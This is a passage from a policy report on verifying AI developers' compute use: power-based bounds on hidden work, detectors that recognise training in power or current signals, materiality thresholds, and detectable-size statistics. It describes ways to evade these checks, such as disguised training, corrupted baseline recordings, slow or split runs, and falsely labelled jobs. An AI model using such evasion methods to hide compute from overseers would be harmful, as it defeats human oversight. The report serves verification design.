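The drop to 0.34 requires re-running the declared work at the operator's clock speed. Verifiers don't yet have a deployable way to observe that speed from outside, and without it β stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues also had to assume how far an energy measurement on one chip applies to another. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2% or 3%, but a larger error, of the kind they suggest for chips from different makers, would raise the bound from 0.34 to about 0.54.

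The next drop comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful. The 0.51-picojoule figure came from multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured part of a real language model in two configurations and found a minimum of 2.53 picojoules per operation. This is a reasonable example of useful work, but other useful work might use less energy. If the verifier assumes only that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as serious training probably would, the first row falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

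Even 0.059 is a lot of compute for the example developer. At peak speed its fleet could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a month, and 5.9% of that is 1.5 × 10²⁵, roughly 15 times the undeclared workload of 10²⁴ FLOP. The comparison is only indicative, because the measurements come from individual A100s and the example's chips are H100s. Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the formula for a whole facility. They also read the energy from the chip's own sensor, whereas a meter on the power feed would include cooling and conversion losses, which would add uncertainty.

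### Recognising training in a power signal

The calculation of β uses only total energy and ignores changes in power over time, which contain more information about what kind of work is running. Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying workloads from power readings would be difficult against a well-resourced state, but thought it might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code. Several studies from 2026 have since tested the idea on a small scale, with encouraging results.

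Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the regular power cycle of a large training run. About once a second, the chips calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power. Inference has no such regular cycle because requests start and finish at different times. In a real training run, the cycle's frequency drifts as machines slow down or heat up, so the study uses a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

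The test data were simulated five-minute traces, each with one dominant workload, either training or inference, above a background of smaller jobs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when their rhythm drifted a great deal. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it detected 33%.

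Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught 87% of these runs within a day. The detector raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days with no dominant training run. In a test on a small language model, the same disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%. Whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model is unknown.

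Other studies measure individual chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The method resembles Baker and colleagues' signature option. A statistical model was fitted to recordings of permitted activity (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle), with no examples of AI training, and flagged anything else.

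This model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training mixed with inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but only about half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is very uncertain. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 an hour.

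Kimpson compares these results with two earlier studies that trained classifiers on labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, also measured an H200's current. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training with Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that nine types of GPU report about themselves, such as power, utilisation and memory use.

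| Study | Evidence | Main result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues, datacentre power | Simulated facility | At least 96% of undisguised training found | 1% of five-minute traces |
| Kimpson, supply current | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | 1 in 8.8 hours |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, supply current | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Part of the accuracy figure |
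| Rahman and Tajdari, chip telemetry | Nine GPU types | 98% accuracy | Part of the accuracy figure |

Accuracy counts missed training and false alarms together, so an auditor can't tell from the 98% figure how often honest inference would set off an alarm. That figure was also measured under ordinary conditions. Kimpson reports that detection fell to 43% for one disguise in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48% and 88% for a similar one in Gargiulo and Kulp's. A second test in Gargiulo and Kulp's study brought it back to at least 98%. Kimpson's own experiments didn't include that disguise, so his higher detection rate doesn't show that his method is better.

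### Honest work that looks suspicious

All of these detectors can wrongly flag an honest developer. The rhythm detector responds to any load with a regular rhythm like that of training. Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of inference and servers that only process prompts as possible examples. They also found a regular oscillation on an A100 that was caused by the chip's own power management.

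The current probe flags anything missing from its list of permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the model flagged every window of prompt reading. Signatures also vary from day to day. In a rougher check, a model based on a few minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so the recordings should cover several sessions.

Mistakes in the recordings can also make the monitor miss training with no sign that anything is wrong. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the data used to model normal activity but included it in the data used to set the alarm threshold. The threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. He recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and later test the monitor with known training that resembles the permitted work as closely as hidden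 training might.

This approach suits a service that does the same few things every day, but it suits exploratory research much less well, because a researcher with a grant of unassigned compute may run a new kind of program every day. Recording each program in advance would take away most of the freedom the grant was meant to provide. Without those recordings, the monitor would classify her ordinary experiments as undeclared work.

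### Why recognising training doesn't measure it

A detector can show with near certainty that a chip is training without indicating how many operations it performed. Both of the newer methods are designed to discard that information. Kimpson's model describes the shape of the current but not its overall strength. The datacentre detector compares each possible rhythm with the rest of the signal at that moment, so that a change in total power doesn't look like training.

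If a detector correctly reports that 1,000 chips trained a model for 30 days, the auditor can conclude that training occupied 720,000 GPU-hours. The chips performed about 5 × 10²³ useful operations if the MFU was 20%, and about 1.3 × 10²⁴ if it was 50%, but she can't determine which from the detector's report. The report also doesn't show that the work produced anything, since Kimpson's monitor flagged even a run that threw away every update to its model.

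An inspector at a site that has promised to run only inference can treat any training as a reason to investigate. The example developer trains models every day, so its auditor would need to know which run a signal came from and how large that run was. To estimate the run's size, Kimpson and colleagues refer back to total energy, which gives only the weak bound described above.

A single meter for the whole fleet would probably miss a small run. In the simulations, the dominant workload normally had 90% of the AI load's peak power. Each of four background training runs had 1.25%, which the detector's threshold classed as normal. An undeclared run on 1,000 of the example's 100,000 chips would be about the size of one of those background runs. The detector still found every dominant run when its share fell to 20%, but that is twenty times the undeclared run's share. Meters on smaller groups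 of chips would make the same run a larger part of the reading for its group.

### Which errors matter if the logs are honest?

If the company cooperates and has reliable logs, most of the uncertainty behind β disappears. The auditor can look up the number format and clock speed instead of guessing them from an electricity reading. She can also read the training code to see which computations it repeats, and compare the reported MFU with the chips' counters. In the case where a formula had omitted the repeated forward pass, the two figures agreed to within one percentage point after the correction. An error of one point in 34 on the example's planned run would equal about 100,000 GPU-hours.

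Most of the errors that matter here are about definitions. The developer should state which operations its MFU includes, which peak speed it divides by, and whether the average covers restarts, and it should use the same rules for every run. A consistent error does little harm when the auditor compares one month with the next, but if reported MFU rose from 25% to 31% because the developer began to count another component, the rise would look like a real change in efficiency.

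If the developer may be dishonest, the counters lose much of their value. They measure chips that the developer controls, and according to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant ways of reading them that a verifier would need don't exist yet. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry has the same weakness, however accurate their classifier is. The verifier has to rely on outside instruments instead, and the energy used per operation, the clock speed and the truth of the declaration all become serious sources of error.

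The case of a few insiders falls between these two. The company as a whole wants an accurate account, and only some of its records are suspect. If a research team reports its own MFU and a separate infrastructure team collects readings from the chips' counters, an insider in the research team can easily misstate the MFU but may be unable to alter the readings.

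## Does materiality from financial auditing carry over to compute?

Financial auditors also find discrepancies that nobody can fully explain, and they don't pursue every one. They concentrate on material errors, meaning those that could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, and they have a method for deciding in advance how large an error must be to count. An auditor reconciling a compute budget could use the same method to set a threshold in GPU-hours, so she would at least know when to stop investigating a gap.

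### How auditors set the level

Auditors in many countries follow ISA 320, *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), issued by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes its own edition, *ISA (UK) 320* (2025). Under that edition, a misstatement, whether a wrong figure or an omission, is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts.

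The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed American companies, takes its test for materiality from the US Supreme Court. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2105*, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. To plan an audit, the auditor has to turn this test into a specific amount of money.

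Suppose a manufacturer earns $100 million before tax and its auditor sets overall materiality at 5% of that profit, or $5 million. If the accounts contain two errors of $4 million that both inflate profit, each is below that amount, but together they overstate profit by $8 million. The auditor would probably miss both if she designed her tests to find only errors of $5 million or more. She therefore plans her tests around a lower amount, called performance materiality, to allow for errors that add up and errors she never finds. If she sets it at 75% of overall materiality, it is $3.75 million.

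She also keeps a list of the errors she finds, leaving out those that are "clearly trivial". The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025) reserves this term for errors that are obviously inconsequential by any measure of size, nature or circumstances. If she has any doubt, she lists the error. At 5% of overall materiality, the cut-off for clearly trivial errors is $250,000.

These percentages are professional conventions, not legal requirements. The FRC gives 5% of pre-tax profit only as an example for a manufacturer, and 1% of revenue or expenses as an example for a not-for-profit organisation. It accepts higher or lower figures. Neither the FRC nor the PCAOB gives a percentage for performance materiality, so the 75% is an assumption. The cut-off for trivial errors follows the auditing website Ciferi, which reports in *What is the clearly trivial threshold?* that most firms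 use 3% to 5% of overall materiality.

### The same percentages applied to a fleet

If the auditor of the example developer treats a month's capacity as the equivalent of profit, she gets the following levels.

| Level | Rule | Manufacturer | Developer, GPU-hours | Chips for the whole month | FLOP at 40% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | 5% of profit or capacity | $5 million | 3.6 million | 5,000 | about 5 × 10²⁴ |
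| Performance materiality | 75% of overall | $3.75 million | 2.7 million | 3,750 | about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Clearly trivial | 5% of overall | $250,000 | 180,000 | 250 | about 3 × 10²³ |

An undeclared workload of 720,000 GPU-hours is four times the trivial level, so the auditor would list it if she came across it. But it is only a fifth of overall materiality, so she would not have designed her tests to find it. Even the developer's planned run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs about 3.5 million GPU-hours, falls just below overall materiality. If the financial rules were applied to compute unchanged, the developer could omit one of its large named runs from its account and the auditor could still call the account materially correct.

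She could reasonably object that capacity is the wrong benchmark. Capacity is a total, so it is more like revenue than profit, which is what remains after costs. The FRC notes that auditors normally apply a lower percentage to revenue than to profit. At 1% of capacity, overall materiality would be 720,000 GPU-hours, equal to the undeclared workload.

The unexplained residual is probably the closest equivalent to profit in a compute account, since both are what remains after subtracting everything else. But 5% of the example's residual is only 36,000 GPU-hours, and this materiality level would fall as the developer's records improved, reaching zero if there were no residual. The level therefore varies a hundredfold, from 36,000 to 3.6 million GPU-hours, depending on the benchmark, and accounting convention provides little basis for choosing one.

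### Who relies on a compute statement?

A financial auditor considers what users of the accounts need as a group, not what each one needs. This simplification makes sense for investors, who mostly want to know how much money the company makes and what it is worth.

Readers of a compute statement want to know different things. A board may want to know whether anyone ran a project without approval, while a regulator may ask whether any training run crossed a legal threshold. Employees might want to check that safety research received the share of compute management promised.

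A percentage suits the employees' question because the promise is itself a percentage. If management promised 20% and the account shows 20.5%, an error of one percentage point could reverse the conclusion. The other two questions are about individual workloads, so a percentage works poorly for them. If 5,000 small experiments each used 720 GPU-hours more than recorded, the total error would be 3.6 million GPU-hours, but the board and the regulator might have nothing to act on. A single secret job of 720,000 GPU-hours could matter to both, even though it is a fifth of that total.

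Auditing has some experience with readers other than investors. The FRC points out that legislators and regulators are often the main users of a public body's accounts and may use them for decisions that aren't economic. A compute auditor could adopt this broader view of who the readers are. She would still need to ask what each reader is deciding, because a single materiality level would be too strict for some questions and far too loose for others.

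### Does harm grow with the fleet?

A percentage threshold makes sense for profit because a $5 million error matters less to investors in a larger company. If the company earns $10 billion, the error changes its profit by 0.05%, and hardly anyone would pay a different price for its shares.

A materiality level of 5% of total compute lets a developer omit more FLOP as its fleet grows, but the size of the fleet doesn't change what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce. A developer with 10,000 chips could omit about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month, and one with a million chips could omit about 5 × 10²⁵.

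The manufacturer's 5 per cent would be far too high a threshold for the largest developers. Epoch AI's power-based estimate put OpenAI's fleet at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 5 per cent of that is 87,000 chips. At an MFU of 40%, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. An auditor who used the manufacturer's percentage could therefore overlook a run almost large enough to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

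There is a case for letting the materiality level rise over time. A secret model may be dangerous mainly if it can compete with the best models that others have, and the compute behind those models has grown enormously. This supports tying the level to the best models in the world, but not letting a developer omit more because it has bought more chips.

A better argument for setting the threshold as a percentage is that errors in logs and meters tend to grow with the number of chips, so a fixed threshold becomes harder to check as the fleet expands. This limits what an auditor can find, but it doesn't affect how much harm an omitted run could do.

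### Errors made on purpose

Most gaps in a compute account have innocent explanations. Financial accounts also contain many honest errors, and an auditor who tests a reasonable sample can usually estimate roughly how large the remaining errors might be.

Someone who knows that the auditor ignores gaps below 3.6 million GPU-hours can hide a workload that uses 3.5 million. Companies have exploited percentage thresholds in accounting the same way. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complaining about companies that deliberately recorded errors within a fixed percentage and then defended them as too small to matter.

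An auditor could keep her materiality level secret, but this probably wouldn't work for long. Staff would see which discrepancies she asked about each month and could guess the level from them. Varying her tests would be safer, because an insider who stayed below last month's level might still be caught this month.

### Is there a second record?

In double-entry bookkeeping, a company records each transaction in at least two accounts. When it sells goods on credit, it adds the price both to its revenue and to the amount its customer owes. The auditor can write to the customer to confirm the debt, so a company that invents a sale must also invent a customer or find a real one willing to lie.

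The compute identity resembles double-entry bookkeeping in that an hour missing from logged work must appear as idle time, an outage or part of the residual. But the developer usually produces all these records itself. A cloud company's records are the closest equivalent to a customer's confirmation in a financial audit, but they cover only rented chips and don't show whether a job trained the model named in the approval.

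The analogy with financial auditing therefore works best for hours on rented chips and worst for the purpose of work on owned chips. An auditor could report a small error in the rented hours with some confidence. The same percentage reported for the purpose of work on owned chips would look equally reliable, even though almost no evidence from outside the developer supported it.

### The reply from within auditing

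An experienced auditor would object to applying a percentage so mechanically. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) gives the example of a company that has overstated its net income by 4%. The managers and the auditor call the error immaterial because no item in the accounts is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC's staff accept a percentage as a first step, but reject this reasoning because relying exclusively on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

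The staff say a small error may be material if, for example, it hides an unlawful transaction, affects whether the company complies with regulations, or concerns a small division that is very important to the company's future. They also warn against assuming that small deliberate errors are immaterial. Intent can be strong evidence that an error is material, since managers who falsify a figure presumably believe the true one would matter to investors, but intent alone doesn't make an error material.

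This fits a secret workload well. The 720,000 GPU-hours are only 1% of the month's capacity, but an insider who hides them probably expects the board to object. If a regulator has forbidden the run, the omission also hides a breach of the law. Even the 5% rule of thumb, as the SEC staff describe it, makes an exception for especially serious cases such as self-dealing or misappropriation by senior management. That exception would seem to cover a chief executive who uses the company's chips to build a model loyal to himself.

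The staff's treatment of offsetting errors is also useful. If a company overstates both revenue and expenses, its profit may be correct, but its accounts can still be materially misleading. The example developer had a similar problem when 720,000 GPU-hours of unapproved work made its total budget variance look smaller. By the staff's reasoning, the auditor should judge the unapproved work on its own before looking at the total.

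Auditing therefore offers good reasons to take a small secret run seriously once somebody has found it, but much less help with finding one. The PCAOB says it is ordinarily not practical to design tests for errors that are material only because of their nature, and the FRC takes a similar view. An auditor who plans her tests around 2.7 million GPU-hours may never see a smaller run that she would have considered serious. The bulletin also contains only the SEC staff's interpretations, not formal SEC rules, and leaves open whether events can be material to investors for non-financial reasons.

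American securities law also makes accurate record-keeping a duty in its own right, an idea that may be more useful for compute. According to the SEC staff, companies that report to the agency must record their transactions accurately in reasonable detail, even where an error would be immaterial. "Reasonable detail" means the detail that would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. Knowingly falsifying the records may be a crime. An auditor who discovers an illegal act must make sure that the board's audit committee knows about it, even if the act has no material effect on the accounts.

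A rule for compute could work the same way. Developers would have to log every job and its true purpose, whatever its size, and the auditor would report any deliberately false entry to the board, without having to argue about whether 720,000 GPU-hours is a lot. The SEC's staff don't expect companies to spend heavily on correcting small mistakes, and a compute rule could make the same allowance, so that nobody would have to reconstruct the purpose of a two-minute job that crashed.

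Reporting a secret run to management could be unwise if management ordered it. The FRC notes that the law sometimes forbids auditors to discuss an error with a company, for example when money-laundering rules bar them from alerting it to an investigation. A compute auditor who suspects the chief executive would need a way to report to a regulator or to independent board members instead.

### A precedent from carbon emissions

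Materiality can apply to a physical quantity. Under the European Union's Emissions Trading System, power stations, factories and airlines must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Independent verifiers check their emission reports, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets the materiality levels. The level is 5% of reported emissions for an airline that emits up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2% for a larger one. Industrial sites have the same two levels, with 2% for the largest category. Better Regulation's *Article 43p Materiality level* shows the same split for fuel suppliers from January 2025.

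The article that sets the percentages gives no reason for the difference. A likely reason is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage and requires the same allowance whoever emits it. An airline that emits 10 million tonnes could misreport 500,000 tonnes before reaching a 5% materiality level, but only 200,000 before reaching a 2% level. The largest airline in the lower group emits 500,000 tonnes in total. Checking a large emitter more precisely is probably also cheaper per tonne.

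| Airline's annual emissions, tonnes | Materiality level | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5% | 25,000 |
| 600,000 | 2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250,000 | 2% | 25,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 2% | 200,000 |

The lower percentage only partly corrects for size. Once a large airline emits more than 1.25 million tonnes, its materiality level in tonnes is again higher than that of any airline in the lower group. At 2%, the example developer's materiality level would be 1.44 million GPU-hours, twice the undeclared workload. With ten times as many chips, it would be 14.4 million GPU-hours.

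A total is also more informative for emissions than for compute. A hundred thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by the same amount whether they come from one chimney or fifty, so a 1% error in the total hides about 1% of the damage. The effect of compute usually depends on how it is distributed across runs. Using 720,000 GPU-hours in one run could produce a model, but adding 1,000 of them to each of 720 unrelated experiments may produce nothing of interest.

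The verifier's methods transfer to compute better than the percentages do. The European Commission requires verifiers to compare the fuel an airline reports burning with the fuel it bought, and to check its list of flights against air traffic data from organisations such as Eurocontrol. Those records come from outside the airline, and electricity bills and cloud invoices could provide a similar outside check for chips. The airline or factory must also correct every error the verifier reports to it, including immaterial ones, and the verifier may still treat an error below the numerical level as material because of its nature or circumstances. The European Commission has since combined a numerical level with expert judgement in a similar way in its rules for verifying emissions from goods imported into the EU.

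It would be risky to copy the regulation's rule that permitted measurement uncertainty doesn't count as a misstatement. The rule is fair to a factory whose meter is slightly inaccurate. For compute, though, even under the most favourable bound in the power-meter study by Kimpson and colleagues, it could exempt discrepancies of up to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month across the example fleet before the materiality level applied.

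### A threshold in operations

For questions a board or regulator is likely to ask about secret work, the materiality level should be an absolute amount of compute, based on what that compute could do. Inspectors of nuclear material reason similarly, starting from the quantity that could make one bomb.

Suppose the example developer's board decides that it must know about any run of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, because a run of that size could substantially alter one of its models. The auditor then has to convert the amount into GPU-hours. As Baker and colleagues recommend, she should assume a high MFU, so that an efficient run can't slip under the level. At 50%,

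10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.50 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 560,000 GPU-hours.

That is about 0.8% of the example's monthly capacity. The same amount would be 0.08% of the monthly capacity of a million-chip fleet.

The materiality level should apply to a workload's whole life, because the insider can run it slowly. Spread over a year, 560,000 GPU-hours come to about 47,000 a month, or 65 chips running continuously. That is well below the 180,000 GPU-hours that the literal transfer would treat as clearly trivial. The SEC staff describe a similar problem in financial accounts, where immaterial errors recur for several years until their combined effect becomes material. A compute auditor should therefore carry unexplained hours forward from month to month.

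The insider can also spread the work over several sites. The PCAOB requires a lower level for each location of a company than for the company as a whole. If the developer has four data centres and the insider divides his run equally among them, each holds only 140,000 GPU-hours of it, so the auditor's level at each site would have to be below that to detect the run. Large training runs are hard to divide between distant sites, but a set of smaller jobs that each contribute to the same model is easier to divide.

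No single materiality level covers every danger. A level low enough to catch fine-tuning would require the auditor to investigate almost every experiment. Financial auditors handle this problem by setting lower levels for sensitive items, such as transactions between a company and the people who control it, because readers of the accounts care about these even when the sums are small. The equivalent for compute might be any job that changes the weights of the developer's most capable model, or any job started by someone who can edit the scheduler's log. The auditor could check the purpose of these jobs regardless of their size.

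Percentages would still help her decide where to spend her time. She might read the full approval for every grant above 1% of capacity and check a sample of the rest, perhaps weighted by GPU-hours so that large jobs are more likely to be picked. She might also start with the team whose share of cancelled time had risen most. But she couldn't conclude from a grant's small share of capacity that nothing in it mattered.

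Financial auditors set materiality using their own professional judgement. A compute auditor is less able to do this, because judging what a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could do requires knowledge of AI that an accountant may not have. The board or a regulator should probably set the amount with technical advice and lower it as training methods improve. They would have little to copy, because compute accounting has no generally accepted standard. The 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 US order was also an absolute amount, but it determined which runs developers had to report, not how large an error in a compute account could be.

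In a passage that the SEC staff quote, American accounting standard-setters reason that the amount considered immaterial may rise when an item is harder to measure. Their example is that a company can estimate its unpaid bills more closely than the possible cost of a lawsuit. This is reasonable when everyone is trying to estimate the same uncertain sum, but in a compute account it would give an insider the most freedom to hide usage where the meters are worst. If the auditor's check can't detect a run of 560,000 GPU-hours, she should leave the threshold where it is and report the smallest run she can rule out.

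## How large must an undeclared workload be to stand out?

An auditor needs to know how much her figures vary when nobody is hiding anything before she can report the smallest run she can rule out. If the residual in an honest month can range from 0% to 2% of capacity, a secret job that adds half a percentage point will look ordinary. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for about 50 years, because they have to decide whether a few kilograms of missing plutonium are a measurement error or material for a bomb.

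### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting their material to weapons. For each area of a plant, the operator takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. This gives the stock that ought to be there, and the operator then measures what is there. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) calls the difference material unaccounted for (MUF):

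MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and ships 690 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If it measures only 104 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg.

Whether 6 kg is alarming depends partly on the form of the material. Inspectors can count fuel rods, so the MUF for rods should be zero. Every measurement of a liquid or powder contains some error, so even an honest plant will have a MUF a little above or below zero. Inspectors therefore estimate the standard deviation of MUF, which is roughly how far measurement error typically pushes it from the true figure. A compute account involves both counting and estimating, because an auditor can count the chips but has to estimate much of what they did.

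Inspectors are looking for a fixed amount of material, called the significant quantity, which is enough that they can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive from it. For plutonium it is 8 kg, however large the plant, but measurement error grows with the amount of material the plant handles. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1% when a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, closes its balance. That is 1 kg for a plant that handles 100 kg a year, but 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, for one that handles 8,000 kg.

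This difficulty arises at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. According to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, one significant quantity is about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through Rokkasho annually. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990 that, with a 1% error in the accounts and one stocktaking a year, a loss would have to reach 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, before accounting could reliably detect it. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, so they don't depend on accounting alone.

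The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a loss of nuclear material. Someone can remove material and let the loss become part of material unaccounted for (MUF), hoping it passes for measurement error. An unlogged workload similarly adds to the unexplained residual in a compute account. Or they can keep the missing material on the books, so that the totals still balance and an inspector has to measure individual containers to find the loss. A job logged under a false purpose is similar. The IAEA also warns that an operator could use unverified entries, such as discarded waste, to adjust MUF to any figure it liked. Falsely reported outages could do the same in a compute account.

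### From a margin of error to a detectable size

The detectable size is the smallest undeclared workload that a check would flag with a given probability at a given rate of false alarms. To calculate it, the auditor needs s, the standard deviation of the residual over honest months, as a share of monthly capacity. Because s measures how much the residual varies rather than how large it is, a developer whose residual was exactly 1% every month would have an s of zero, and any change would be suspicious.

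Suppose the auditor knows the average honest residual and subtracts it, so that honest months average zero, and suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that tends to result when many small, independent errors add up. She is looking only for too much unexplained compute, so she uses a one-sided test and draws an alarm line above zero. In a normal distribution, 5% of values are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so an alarm line at 1.645 s gives a false alarm in 5% of honest months.

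An undeclared workload moves the whole curve upwards by its own size. A workload of exactly 1.645 s would centre the curve on the alarm line, and the check would miss it half the time. To be above the line in 95% of months, the centre of the curve has to be another 1.645 s higher:

detectable size = 1.645 s + 1.645 s = 3.29 s.

Lyman gives the same factor for a measure the IAEA once used to describe what accounting could detect at a given plant. A smaller s helps because the honest and dishonest curves overlap less. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* illustrates this for nuclear material. The formula gives these results for the example developer.

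| Standard deviation s | Detectable size, share of capacity | Chips for the whole month | GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | about 3,300 | 2.4 million | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3% | 9.9% | about 9,900 | 7.1 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 10% | 32.9% | about 33,000 | 23.7 million | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

The undeclared workload of 720,000 GPU-hours is less than a third of the smallest figure in the table. The auditor would need an s of about 0.3% to detect it reliably.

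The 5% and 95% are conventions. An advisory group recommended the IAEA's numerical goals in 1977, and *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that the group described them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The IAEA's glossary now gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate, which would raise the detectable size to about 4.0 s. Lyman, by contrast, argues that after the attacks of September 2001, people should accept more false alarms for a better chance of catching a diversion. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the detectable size would be about 2.5 s, but the auditor would have to investigate one in five honest months.

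Even a 5% false-alarm rate gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no undeclared workloads. A board that treated an alarm as proof of wrongdoing would soon accuse an innocent developer, so an alarm is a reason to ask questions.

Extreme months may also be more common than the bell curve predicts, because a few large events, such as a crashed run or a cluster missing from the list, can account for most of a month's discrepancy. The auditor would then have to raise her alarm line to keep false alarms at 5%.

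### Which margin of error is realistic?

No frontier developer has published its s, so choosing a row of the table requires judgement. Earlier comparisons mostly provide single errors, which give a rough idea of scale but don't show how much the errors vary from month to month.

An s of 1% is plausible when the auditor compares logged hours with physical capacity, provided that outside records confirm the number of chips and the developer classifies its hours consistently. A meter can fairly easily detect whether a chip was running. But the bookkeeping would have to be good, since leaving 1,000 rented chips off the list is enough to cause a 1% error.

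For operations, 3% seems more realistic. After engineers corrected the MFU formula that had left out repeated work, the result still differed from the chips' own counters by about one point in 34, or 3%. A similar figure may apply to the division of hours between research and customers, because recording each chip by its assignment misclassified 4% of the example fleet's capacity.

The comparison between approved and logged compute probably belongs in the 10% row, because a two-week pause in one large run left 6.72 million GPU-hours, or 9% of the month's capacity, either idle or used by other teams. An auditor who had to infer operations from electricity alone could be in the same position or worse, given how much hidden work the power-draw bound allows.

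### What would the check catch?

The next table gives the chance that a one-month check would flag various workloads if each one is entirely undeclared, adds its full size to the discrepancy and finishes within the month. The first two sizes use the approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, at an MFU of 40%.

| Workload | GPU-hours | Share of capacity | s = 1% | s = 3% | s = 10% |
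|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment: 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 84 | 0.0001% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning: 100 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | 420 | 0.0006% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The example's undeclared workload | 720,000 | 1% | 26% | 9% | 6% |
| The example's planned run, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 million | 4.9% | over 99% | 49% | 12% |
| A run the size of GPT-4's | 14 million | 19.5% | over 99% | over 99% | 62% |
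| A run the size of Llama 3's | 21 million | 29.5% | over 99% | over 99% | 90% |

The figure for GPT-4 uses Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI trained it with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure for Llama 3 comes from multiplying the 16,384 chips Meta used by 54 days.

The check is useless for detecting the small experiment or the fine-tuning job, because it raises an alarm 5% of the time whether or not they take place. Even at an s of 1%, somebody could fine-tune the 100-billion-parameter model more than 5,000 times in a month before the total reached the detectable size. Running an existing model for a private purpose needs far less compute than training one, so the check is no better at finding that.

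At the other end of the table, a developer with decent records could hardly train a new GPT-4 in a month without anyone noticing the missing hours. But this depends on comparing logged hours with capacity. If the developer logs the run under a vague research grant, the 10% column applies instead, and the auditor would miss the run about four times in ten.

The planned run is in between, and its chance of detection depends heavily on how accurate the records are. It would almost certainly raise an alarm if s were 1%, but the chance would be little better than half if s were 3%.

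### The effect of time

Carrying unexplained hours forward helps the auditor detect an insider who uses fewer chips for longer, but how much it helps depends on the kind of error in her figures.

Some errors vary from month to month, for instance when an engineer records a repair a few days late, and these tend to cancel over a year. Other errors persist, perhaps because the log omits the same test cluster every month. The IAEA calls varying errors random and persistent ones systematic, and notes that repeating a measurement reduces only random error.

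Suppose the example developer has independent monthly errors with a standard deviation of 3%, and also a persistent error whose size and direction the auditor doesn't know, with a standard deviation of 1%. Averaged over twelve months, the independent errors shrink to 3% ÷ √12 ≈ 0.87%. The persistent error stays at 1%. Together they give

s = √(0.87² + 1²) ≈ 1.32%,

detectable size = 3.29 × 1.32% ≈ 4.4% of capacity, every month for a year.

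| Period | s of the monthly average | Detectable share of capacity | Chips running throughout | Total GPU-hours by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.16% | 10.4% | 10,400 | 7.5 million |
| 3 months | 2.00% | 6.6% | 6,600 | 14 million |
| 12 months | 1.32% | 4.4% | 4,400 | 38 million |
| 36 months | 1.12% | 3.7% | 3,700 | 95 million |

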